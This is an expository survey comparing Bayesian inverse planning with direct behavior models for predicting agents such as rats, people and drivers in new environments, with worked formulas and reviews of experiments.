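# Predicting agents in new environments: Bayesian inverse planning compared with direct models of behavior

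## The problem of predicting an agent in a new environment

In psychology, robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its surroundings, such as a rat in a maze, a driver or a trained computer program. Researchers often need to predict what an agent will do in a place where nobody has watched it act, and they have two broad ways to do this. Inverse planning infers which goals (and sometimes which beliefs) would make the agent's observed actions a sensible plan, then computes a new plan toward the same goals in the new place. A direct behavior model maps situations and past behavior to future actions without computing a plan toward any goal.

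A maze that the psychologists Tolman and Honzik built for rats shows how the two approaches can disagree. Three alleys of different lengths run from a starting point to food. Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) later tested simulated rats on the same task in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*. Suppose a rat has taken the shortest alley 45 times, the middle one four times and the longest once. Suppose too that the two shorter alleys join just before the food, and that a barrier now closes the stretch they share. The rat runs into the barrier and returns to the start. An observer who has kept a tally of its choices rules out the shortest alley and predicts the next most frequent choice, the middle one. Another observer, who has concluded that the rat is after the food, checks which routes still reach it and predicts the longest alley, because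 it is the only one still open.

This example is not enough reason to side with her. Her prediction assumes that the rat knows the two alleys join, and a rat that didn't know this would sensibly try the middle one. The tally is also about the crudest direct model of behavior. A model fitted to many rats and many barriers might well predict the longest alley here without including food in its calculation.

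Real animals seem to fall between the two pictures. de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, trained nine rats, and 18 people in virtual reality, to reach a hidden goal on a ten-by-ten floor. They then removed sections of floor to cut the direct route, in 25 successive layouts of ten trials each, and tested which of three learning algorithms gave the highest probability to the moves that followed. A model-free algorithm stores how good each action has been in each place and has no map, so it is the closest of the three to habit. A model-based algorithm searches a map for the best route. The third, the successor representation, learns which places tend to follow which and combines that with the location of the reward, so it needs no search. The successor representation fitted best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials.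 The model-free algorithm fitted worst in both species, although the people's paths also had features of the model-based planner in early trials on a new layout. All three algorithms started with correct values for the original goal, so the experiment bears on how animals use a goal but does not test whether an observer could infer one.

### States, actions, policies and goals

Most of the research uses the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choice over time. A state, s, is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next; for the rat, that means its own position and the positions of the walls and the food. An action, a, is a move open to the agent. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is a number for how good it is, for this agent, to take that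 action in that state, and a negative reward is a cost. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a when in state s. An ideal agent has the policy with the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A goal is a state or an object that brings the agent a high reward when the agent reaches it. Martinet and colleagues define planning as mentally evaluating alternative sequences of actions to find the best path to a goal. In the notation above, planning means using T to look ahead. Often the agent cannot see the whole state, so it must act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

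Textbooks usually treat the reward as part of the environment. For predicting agents, it is more convenient to treat it as part of the agent, as *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) does. The environment then consists of the states, actions and transitions, and the agent has its own reward function, discount factor, policy and limits on what it can see. Two agents in the same maze can therefore want and notice different things.

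The barrier in the rat's maze changes T. Inverse planning carries R over to the new situation and recomputes π, while a direct behavior model carries over an estimate of π from the states the agent happened to visit. A complete policy would cover the barrier too, since it assigns a probability to every action in every state, but fifty runs through an open maze give the observer no data on that part of the policy.

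### What "new" means

A barrier is only one kind of change. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey of how learning agents cope with unfamiliar conditions, lists four parts of a decision process that can vary: where the agent starts, the transitions, the reward and the observations. Most of the work it reviews varies the transitions. An observer predicting the agent must also consider that the agent may be a different one and that the observer's own data may be faulty.

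Studies of prediction most often change the layout. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of short animations modeled on experiments with infants. In some trials, a figure jumps over a wall to reach an object, and then the wall disappears, so an efficient agent should now go straight to the object. Other trials change how much effort an action takes, by putting a harder obstacle in front of one of two objects, or change which goals are available, by showing together two objects that the figure had only met separately. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies only changes in the available goals. Its artificial agents learn to walk to a single goal object in each environment and are then tested on pairs of objects in combinations that training never included.

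What the agent knows can change while everything else stays the same. If someone moves the food while the rat is away, a good prediction is that the rat will go to the old place. Many experiments exclude such cases for simplicity. For example, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which infers desires, beliefs and goals from simulated movements, assumes a static environment, fixed beliefs and one goal per episode.

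The remaining changes concern the agent and the data. Rabinowitz and colleagues give their predictor a few past episodes of an agent it has never encountered, then have it predict that agent's behavior in a small grid with new walls and objects. The agent and the grid come from the same random generators that produced the training examples. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, used recordings of real traffic and tested three changes: drivers leaving a roundabout by exits absent from the training data, a different road map, and random noise in the recorded positions. The noise affects only the data the predictor receives, not what happens on the road.

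A "new environment" may be new to the agent or only to the predictor. The rats studied by de Cothi and colleagues had never met the gaps in the floor. The drivers at the roundabout may have used their exit every day, but the predictor had no examples of it. Researchers call a difference between the cases used to fit a predictor and the cases used to test it distribution shift. The size of the shift varies more than the labels suggest. Sun and colleagues warn that their own shifts sound more drastic than they are, because both of their predictors handle short stretches of driving and receive the path that the car is following as an input. In *AGENT*, either the scene changes between the introductory videos and the test, or a screen drops to reveal a hidden part of it. Some experiments also withhold a whole type of trial from training, and a predictor can score well without this added difficulty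 and still score poorly with it.

### When a goal is more than a description

Which method predicts better matters partly for practical reasons. A self-driving car has to anticipate drivers in road layouts missing from its training data. There is also concern about what artificial agents will do in situations that developers cannot test exhaustively beforehand. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives this concern as the motive for its mathematical treatment of the problem.

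There is also a conceptual reason, which starts from the fact that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A utility function, like a reward function, assigns numbers to how good things are for the agent. Every agent maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the action it takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used the same point to argue that being describable as a utility maximizer does not make a system goal-directed.

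Applied to the rat, the trick assigns a utility of 1 to entering the shortest alley. This fits 45 of the 50 runs, and a few more clauses cover the other five. It can't predict what the rat will do at the barrier, because assigning a utility to the next action requires already knowing what that action is. "The rat wants the food" instead assigns utility to an outcome, and the observer works out the actions from the layout. This gives a prediction for every maze with food in it, and any of those predictions can fail. Ronny Fernandez's reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, describes this difference in terms of length, noting that adding a utility function to the description of a twitching robot makes the description longer without improving the predictions.

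An inferred goal is therefore informative to the extent that it predicts behavior the observer did not use to infer it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests for this. It gives each of the 24 distinct objects in its environments a single score for how strongly the agent prefers it, so 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs of objects. It divides the data into four parts, fits the scores on three and checks the predictions on the fourth. Agents with no consistent preferences would fail that check, even if someone later wrote down a utility function that fit their behavior.

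The idea that prediction is the test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) held that a thing has beliefs and desires only relative to somebody's strategy for explaining and predicting it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the strategy, which he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett compares this with the physical stance, from which one predicts by the laws of physics, and the design stance, from which one assumes that a thing will work as its maker intended. People use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring. In Dennett's view, anything whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously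 predictable" from the intentional stance really does have beliefs, and there is no further fact to look for. Inverse planning differs from his strategy in one respect, since it infers the agent's wants from observed actions, whereas Dennett assigns the wants that the agent ought to have.

Dennett applied the intentional stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning. But an engineer can predict a thermostat perfectly well from its wiring, so successful prediction alone is too weak a standard for attributing a goal. A better test is whether we predict behavior more accurately by attributing a goal than by using a model without one. For the agents discussed here, the natural alternative is a direct model of behavior.

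Different attributions of goals or beliefs can predict an agent equally well in every situation so far and still give different predictions in the next one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and says that they left their keycard at home. Whether they believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket makes no difference to predicting that they will go home, but it matters for predicting which room they will search. Bellot and colleagues prove a version of this for ideal agents. Even when the observer knows what the agent is maximizing, past behavior generally only narrows down what it will do under new conditions, because the observer does not know how the agent thinks the world works. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the more philosophical objection that useful attributions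 of goals reveal no objective property of the system. That may be right. It does not affect the comparison of predictions, but it is a reason not to conclude that an agent has a goal inside it because inverse planning predicts its behavior better.

### How to score a prediction

Four measures recur in this research, and they assess different qualities of a prediction. The simplest is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the agent takes the action that the predictor rated most probable. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses accuracy both for the next action alone and for a run of actions reaching ten steps further, which is harder because an early error can cause later ones. Top-1 accuracy ignores confidence, so a predictor that gives the correct action a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%.

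Log loss takes confidence into account. It is the average, over all observed actions, of −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the action the agent took. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. An action that the predictor had rated at 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, while one rated at 50% adds 0.69. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity with its sign reversed to quantify Dennett's standard. Its example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, which goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Guessing at random gives an average log probability of −0.69. The best prediction from the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese, allowing for some error on its part, gives −0.50, so the hypothesis scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and so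 would one that always ran away from it, because the score measures only how well the cheese accounts for the behavior. Chance is a weak baseline, however. The rule "turn toward the smell" predicts this mouse exactly as well as the desire for cheese does, and distinguishing the two would require a changed scene, such as one with a wall between the mouse and the smell.

The usual measure for drivers and pedestrians is average displacement error, the distance in meters between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the time steps of the prediction. Sun and colleagues compute it over 30 steps, after showing the predictor ten steps. The measure is easy to interpret, but it can give too much credit to a prediction that makes no sense as behavior. If a driver is equally likely to take either of two exits, a path midway between them, where no car would drive, scores as well on average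 as a path to one of the exits.

*AGENT* uses a ranking measure borrowed from research on infants, who look longer at events they did not expect. After the introductory videos, the predictor rates how surprising each test video is, in practice by the distance between the path it predicted and the path the figure took. Shu and colleagues pair every surprising video with every expected one that follows the same introduction, then calculate the share of pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher rating. Random ratings would score 50%. Only the order of the ratings affects the score, so a predictor can score well with inaccurate paths, provided they are less accurate for the surprising video in each pair.

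None of these numbers measures whether a prediction is useful to whoever relies on it. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared models of a human driver for a robot car. In an early version of the task, the robot had to get the human to move out of its lane. Most of the wrong predictions still had the human moving over, so the robot chose the correct maneuver anyway, and the researchers had to design a new task in which errors would matter. Even in the new task, the model that treated the driver as pursuing goals owed part of its success to wrong predictions that happened to suit a robot that planned only a few steps ahead.

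## Inverse planning: from observed actions to a goal to a new plan

Inverse planning uses a planner twice, first to compute how likely the agent's observed actions would be under each possible goal, and then to predict its actions in the new environment. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe suggested the name by analogy with vision, which researchers often call inverse graphics because it has to recover a scene from an image, while graphics computes an image from a scene.

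### The method in formulas

Let g stand for a goal and w for an environment, meaning the layout of walls and objects. The observer starts with a prior, P(g | w), the probability of each goal before the agent has moved. For the rat in the three-alley maze, most of the prior might go to the food and a little to every other spot. Baker and colleagues also allow goals such as "reach the cheese by way of this spot", but give each a lower prior. Without the lower prior, an observer could explain any detour by supposing that the agent wanted to make it.

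A planner then works out how good each action is for an agent with each goal:

Q(s, a; g, w) = Σ T(s′ | s, a; w) V(s′; g, w) − C(a)

The sum runs over the states s′ the action might lead to. C(a) is the cost of the action, and V(s′; g, w) is the value of being in s′, which here is minus the expected total cost of reaching g from s′. Suppose that every step has a cost of 1, that moves always succeed and that the food is five steps away. A step toward the food has a Q of −5. A step the other way has a Q of −7, because the agent has to undo it.

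Real agents do not always take the best action. The usual way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better actions with exponentially higher probability:

π(a | s, g, w) = exp(β Q(s, a; g, w)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g, w))

The sum is over all the actions a′ available to the agent. When β is 0, the agent moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. If the rat can only step toward the food or away from it, the probability that it steps toward the food is 0.88 when β is 1 and 0.55 when β is 0.1.

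Bayes' rule turns these action probabilities into probabilities of goals. After the agent has taken actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, the posterior is

P(g | actions, w) ∝ P(g | w) × π(a₁ | s₁, g, w) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ, g, w)

where ∝ means that the observer divides by the total over all goals, so that the results add up to 1. An action counts in favor of a goal only to the extent that other goals would have made it less likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give a clear case. Their 16 participants watched a figure walk around a wall, with three possible destinations marked by letters. When the wall had a gap in it, participants thought one of the destinations less likely than when the wall was solid, because a figure heading there would have taken the shortcut. The figure's path was the same in both versions.

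To predict what the agent will do in a new environment w′, the observer runs the planner again for each goal and averages the results, weighting each goal by its posterior:

P(path | observations, w′) = Σ P(path | g, w′) P(g | observations)

If an agent is 70% likely to want food and 30% likely to want water, the prediction gives a 70% probability to routes to the food and 30% to routes to the water. For the rat at the barrier, entering either of the shorter alleys now has a low Q for the goal of food, provided the rat knows that the two alleys join.

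An observer can also infer goals without a planner, by learning from records of how agents with known goals behave. Baker and colleagues discuss an earlier model of imitation that worked this way. The model can identify a goal in a layout covered by its records, but it has no policy for a layout in which the agent would have to adapt. Inverse planning can make predictions for places where nobody has seen any agent because it computes a plan for every candidate goal, which is also its most computationally demanding step.

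### Rewards minus costs

Having a goal does not settle whether the agent will think it worth the trouble. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people handle this from early childhood by assuming that agents maximize rewards minus costs. In its simplest form, the utility of a plan is

U(plan) = R(outcome) − C(actions)

and the observer infers both parts together:

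P(R, C | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, C) P(R, C)

Agents choose among plans with Boltzmann probabilities, as before, with U in place of Q.

For example, suppose an agent takes object A at a cost of 3, although object B was available at a cost of 1. The observer knows these costs, sets β to 1 and gives three hypotheses about the rewards equal prior probability.

| Hypothesis (reward of A, reward of B) | Utility of A and of B | Chance of taking A | Posterior after the agent takes A | Chance of taking A if it costs 6 |
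|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A (6, 2) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Likes both equally (4, 4) | 1 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Prefers B (2, 6) | −1 and 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

The posterior probability that the agent prefers A is 0.881 divided by the sum of all three chances, 0.881 + 0.119 + 0.002, or 0.88. The third and fourth columns agree only because this sum happens to be almost 1. If the costs stay the same, the observer expects the agent to take A again with probability 0.79. If the cost of A rises to 6, that probability falls to 0.88 × 0.27 plus two very small terms, or about 0.24, so the observer expects the agent to take B despite having only seen it take A.

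The prediction depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. The predicted chance that the agent takes A at a cost of 6 falls from 0.24 to 0.05 if β is 3, and rises to 0.39 if β is 0.1. The list of hypotheses matters even more. If the observer adds a fourth hypothesis, in which A is worth 12 and B is worth 2, and starts with all four equally likely, the prediction rises from 0.24 to 0.61. From one choice of A at a cost of 3, the observer can infer that the agent probably prefers A, but very little about how strong that preference is, and the prediction at a cost of 6 depends on its strength.

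Choosing the option that takes less effort is even less informative. If the agent had taken B, the observer would have assigned a probability of 0.50 to the hypothesis that it prefers B and 0.44 to the hypothesis that it likes both equally. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that even young children reason this way. In one of their experiments, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, then chose cookies when the cookies were closer. Counting its choices would give a tie, but five-year-olds said that the puppet liked crackers more. In another experiment, the children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and that a second liked both treats equally. Both puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, even though neither had tried to climb.

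Costs inferred this way can carry over to a new place along with rewards. One of the tests with adults uses a traveler who crosses two kinds of terrain and may pick up packages on the way. From the route, the model infers which terrain is harder for that traveler and which package is worth more. *The naïve utility calculus*, a separate paper on joint inferences about costs and rewards, describes experiments of this kind in which such a model fit people's judgments better than simple goal inference did.

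### What counts as a goal

The examples so far used short lists of goals, and the prediction depends largely on which goals are listed. Baker and colleagues gave their model examples of a figure curving over an obstacle to reach an object, as in an infant experiment by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. When the obstacle was no longer in the way, the model rated a straight path as much more likely than the old curve. Infants who had seen the obstacle likewise looked longer when the figure still took the curved path. After training on the same curve with no obstacle, the model inferred that the figure's goal included passing through a particular point, and it rated the two paths about equally. An observer without that kind of goal on its list would have had to attribute the curve to clumsiness and predict the straight path.

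In 2009 Baker and colleagues tested how well models with different kinds of goal matched people's predictions. Their 23 participants saw up to four paths by which a figure reached a marked spot. They then judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point, a direct one or one through an intermediate point that it might have been visiting on purpose. A model in which the figure can have a subgoal correlated at 0.96 with the participants' ratings. A model in which a goal is a single location had a correlation of −0.03, because it always predicts the direct path. A third model, in which the figure can change its goal at any step, reached only 0.54, because it explains past detours as changes of mind and so predicts more detours, but not through any particular place.

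The ranking was different when participants only had to say, partway through a figure's path, where it was heading. The model with changing goals did best, at 0.97, and a simple rule based only on the figure's last move scored 0.96. When extended to the prediction task, that rule scored only 0.54. So a cue that is good enough to infer an agent's current goal can be of little use for predicting its route from a different starting point.

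The observer can also apply Bayes' rule to the kinds of goal, to find which kind makes all the observed paths most probable. When Baker and colleagues did this, the kind that best explained the paths in each experiment was also the one that best matched the participants. Bayesian inference can therefore account for why the best match differed between experiments, which might otherwise seem like a weakness.

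### Priors for individual agents

An observer who has watched the same agent several times should also learn what that agent is like. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, add a layer to the model for this purpose. Each agent has its own preferences θ, a list of probabilities of choosing each object as its goal, and its own efficiency β:

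θ ~ Dirichlet(α₁, …, α_G)

β ~ Inverse-Gamma(a, b)

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters α work like counts of imaginary earlier choices. If there are two objects, red and blue, with α set to 1 for each, and an agent plainly goes for the blue object in all eight trials, the expected probability that it will do so again is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8), or 0.9.

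This is a tally of goals, much like the count of alleys that failed at the barrier. Moving the blue object or putting a wall in front of it changes the route the planner computes but not the tally. If the agent can't reach the blue object, the model drops it and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the red object gets all the probability. For an unfamiliar agent, the observer goes back to the prior, because one agent's preference for blue is no evidence about another's.

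The inverse-gamma prior on β allows only positive values. If an agent keeps wandering on its way to objects, the posterior for its β shifts toward lower values and the observer stops expecting short routes from it. The prior also reduces a problem in the two-object example, where the observer had to choose β in advance and the prediction depended on that choice.

### Learning the reward from data

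The modeler has to write down the candidate goals or rewards, and for many agents a short list is not enough. A driver crossing a city cares about time, road types and turns, but nobody knows beforehand how much each one matters. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behavior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents a widely used version for noisy, imperfect navigation and driving data.

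In this version the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as kilometers of highway or number of left turns:

reward(path) = λ₁ f₁(path) + λ₂ f₂(path) + …

The learner looks for a probability distribution over paths whose average features equal those of the recorded paths. Many distributions satisfy this condition. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out one and so adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

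P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Σ exp(reward(path′))

where the sum covers every path the agent could have taken. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths. There is no separate β, because doubling β would have the same effect as doubling all the weights.

Fitting the weights requires planning in every round of training, because each round compares the data with the routes planned under the current weights. If drivers covered an average of 12 kilometers of highway per trip and the model predicts 9, the algorithm raises the weight on highway, plans again and compares again.

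Applying the Boltzmann rule to whole paths instead of single actions can change the predictions. Suppose one road leads straight to the destination, another later splits into two routes, and all three routes are equally good. The maximum-entropy model, which applies the rule to paths, gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that applies the rule at each junction, using the action values from the formulas above, gives the direct road 1/2 and each of the other routes 1/4.

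The learned weights can be used on any map with the same features, including a map of a city the driver has never visited. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which concerns more flexible reward functions, describes this transfer as an advantage of building rewards from features. Relying on features is also a limit, because if a driver avoids a road for a reason that no feature captures, the choice will look like noise. Ziebart and colleagues also use their model's weights, which describe what drivers generally like in a route, to infer a particular driver's goal, the destination, from the first part of a trip.

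Unlike the Bayesian versions, the basic method produces a single best set of weights and no posterior. This may matter little with thousands of trips, but it matters a great deal with one observation. Given only the agent's choice of A in the two-object example, and no limit on A's reward, the method would keep raising that reward and predict that the agent would choose A no matter what getting it required.

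### Beliefs and perception

All these versions assume that the agent knows its surroundings. Baker and colleagues (2009) only sketched how to drop that assumption. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents the full model, called Bayesian theory of mind, which infers an agent's beliefs and perceptions jointly with its goals.

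The main example is a student who leaves his office to find lunch. A Korean food truck stands in the nearer of two parking spots, and a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this as an animation judge that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also judge that he had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the scene.

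For a single action a, the model computes

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

Here s is the actual situation, o is what the agent sees, b₀ and b₁ are its beliefs before and after seeing it, and d is its desires, expressed as a utility for each truck. From right to left, the formula starts with the observer's prior over situations, beliefs and desires. The term P(o | s) represents the assumption that the agent sees whatever lies in its line of sight. The next term represents the assumption that it updates its beliefs sensibly, and the leftmost term is a Boltzmann planner that acts on those beliefs. For a longer path, the model repeats the calculation at each step.

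The formula accounts for the judgment about the student by elimination. If he had liked Korean food best, he would not have walked past the truck, and if he had liked Lebanese best, he would have stayed when he found it. A desire for Mexican food, together with a belief that the truck might be around the corner, makes both parts of the walk likely. The inference also predicts that on a day when the Korean and Mexican trucks are both in view and equally close, he should go to the Mexican one. A record of his lunches would give no reason to expect this, since nobody has ever seen him eat there. Such predictions depend on how accurately the observer has judged his beliefs.

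### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. For the first, they made 78 scenarios by varying the trucks present, the building, the starting point and the path. They left out five in which no rational agent would have behaved as the figure did, and analyzed the other 73. Sixteen participants rated on seven-point scales how much the figure liked each truck and what it had initially believed was in the far spot.

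In the second experiment, 176 participants recruited online had to infer the locations of three food carts from the figure's path through a set of hallways. They couldn't see the carts, but they knew that the figure preferred the Afghani cart to the Burmese one and either of them to the Colombian one, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. For each of 19 paths, participants judged the likelihood of each of the six possible arrangements of the carts.

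The researchers compared the full model with three alternatives. One assumes that the agent always knows the true state of the world, and another assumes that movement takes no effort. The third, a cue-based model, maps features of the motion, such as whether the agent moved toward a truck, directly to participants' ratings, without a planner or any representation of mental states. Its weights are fitted to those ratings. The table gives each model's correlation with participants' average judgment on scenarios held out from the fitting.

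| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Movement costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model clearly did best on desires. The cue-based model did equally well on beliefs, although its predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed finer differences between scenarios. It also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, whereas the Bayesian model kept the same structure for the second task. The Bayesian model's advantage on the hidden carts (0.91 against 0.61) is less certain than those figures suggest, because the 95% interval for the cue-based model runs from 0.10 to 0.83.

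The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back", and the figure of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between those types. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07). Participants' desire ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little for the model to predict there. But the result shows only that the model can tell seven situations apart, which is much weaker evidence than 73 independent successes would be.

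Like a direct behavior model, the cue-based model maps observations straight to an output, but its output is a rating of someone's desires or beliefs rather than a prediction of what they will do next. The model is also a small linear formula, so its failures are weak evidence about what a large network trained on many examples could do.

### Matching observers and predicting agents

Every correlation in these experiments compares a model with people's judgments about an agent, so a model could score a perfect 1.0 by reproducing all of their mistakes. The experiments could not test whether the judgments were true, because the student and the figures in the mazes were animations that followed paths laid out by the experimenters. They had no real desires to infer and made no choices against which a prediction could be checked.

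The fitted values of β show that the models describe the observer's assumptions about the agent. In 2009 Baker and colleagues ran two experiments, one asking participants where a figure was heading now and the other asking where it had been heading earlier. Although the paths were nearly the same, the best-fitting β was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. In the second, the researchers told participants that scientists were unsure how the figures decided where to go. They suggest that this, or the harder task, made participants assume a noisier agent.

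Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe the naive utility calculus as an account of people's intuitive theory of action, not of how people act, and they note that utility theory fails to predict many economic choices. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but works for everyday purposes. Baker and colleagues expect the intuitive theory to be most accurate when people move through space toward food and similar rewards, where they may plan well. In other situations, they say, observers may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a model that closely matches observers' judgments will make the same error.

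Their expectation about movement is plausible, but testing it requires records of real behavior. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by modeling what people did. In its treasure-hunt game, each player had to find which of several wizards held an amulet. On every turn, a player could explore or, at a smaller cost, watch a better-informed character take a step. The researchers' model player infers the character's goal and beliefs by inverse planning, simulates where the character will go next, and watches only as long as that is worth the cost. Across 54 versions of the game, the number of steps it watched correlated at 0.83 with the average for 206 human players. Models that left out the inference about the character or the weighing of costs fit less well. But the researchers had assigned the players their goals, so the study did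 not require inferring a real person's goal from that person's actions.

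## Direct behavior models: imitation and theory-of-mind networks

A direct behavior model needs only records of behavior, not a list of goals or a planner. The difficulty is generalizing from the recorded situations to a new one, and direct models differ mostly in how they do this.

### Counting and extrapolating

The tally of alleys in the rat's maze is the simplest direct model. If C(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a, the predicted probability of that action is

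P(a) = C(a) / Σ C(a′)

Fictitious play, a procedure from game theory, uses this estimate. Each player counts the opponents' past moves and picks the best reply to those frequencies. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock 60% of the time, so the best reply is paper.

An observer can refine the tally by keeping a separate count for each situation, but has to decide which features of a situation matter. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2017 survey, counts that depend on too few features give unreliable predictions, and counts that depend on too many take too long to fill. If a prediction depends on the last five observations and each has ten possible values, the observer needs 100,000 separate distributions. A situation that has never come up has no count. One remedy is case-based reasoning, in which the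 observer looks up the most similar recorded situations and predicts that the agent will do what it did there. This requires a definition of similarity. By most definitions, a maze with one barrier is very similar to the same maze without it, so this method would predict that the rat will take the shortest alley again.

Counting destinations instead of moves avoids some of this trouble, because a destination can stay the same when the route changes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* includes such a count as a baseline for simulated pedestrians with 24 possible destinations. Picking the pedestrian's most frequent destination in ten earlier trips was right 12.3% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random guess. A Bayesian inverse planner that started from the same counts and also saw the first half of the current path was right 34.8% of the time. Some of its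 advantage must come from seeing part of the path.

For anything that moves, another simple method is to assume that it will keep moving as it is. If p_t is its position now and p_{t−1} its position one time step ago, a constant-velocity model predicts that k steps from now it will be at

p_t + k (p_t − p_{t−1})

The formula has no goal, no map and no parameters to fit, and it would predict that the rat runs straight through the barrier. But pedestrians mostly walk in straight lines for a few seconds at a time. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared the constant velocity formula with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, training the networks on four places and testing them on the fifth. The formula's predictions for the next 4.8 seconds had an average displacement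 error of 0.39 meters, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 meters for the two best networks that made a single prediction.

The networks had partly learned patterns specific to the recorded places, as well as how people walk. In one recording, named Hotel, most pedestrians walked vertically across the picture, while in the other four most walked horizontally. A basic network trained on those four had an error of 1.59 meters on Hotel. When the researchers gave it relative movements instead of absolute positions and randomly rotated the training paths, its error fell to 0.30 meters, close to the constant velocity model's 0.27 meters.

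A network can do much better when it trains and predicts in the same place. *PRISA* (2026), a system that monitors intersections with laser sensors, trained networks on the local traffic at three sites. The best network had errors of 0.49 to 0.65 meters over the next 2.4 seconds. Constant velocity, which did badly on turns, had errors of 1.80 to 2.43 meters. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) ran four networks in Tartu, Estonia, that had already been trained on recordings from elsewhere. When each network made one prediction per pedestrian, none beat constant velocity, which had an error of 1.61 meters against 1.75 for the best network. The two studies differ in other ways, since the traffic in *PRISA* includes cars, but the contrast fits what Schöller and colleagues found about networks learning the place where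 they train.

### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning trains a model by supervised learning to output the action that an observed agent took in each situation. The model is a policy π_θ(a | s) with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. Given N recorded pairs of a state and an action, training searches for the θ that minimizes

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

This is the log loss of the policy on the recorded actions. It does not include the agent's reward or the transition function.

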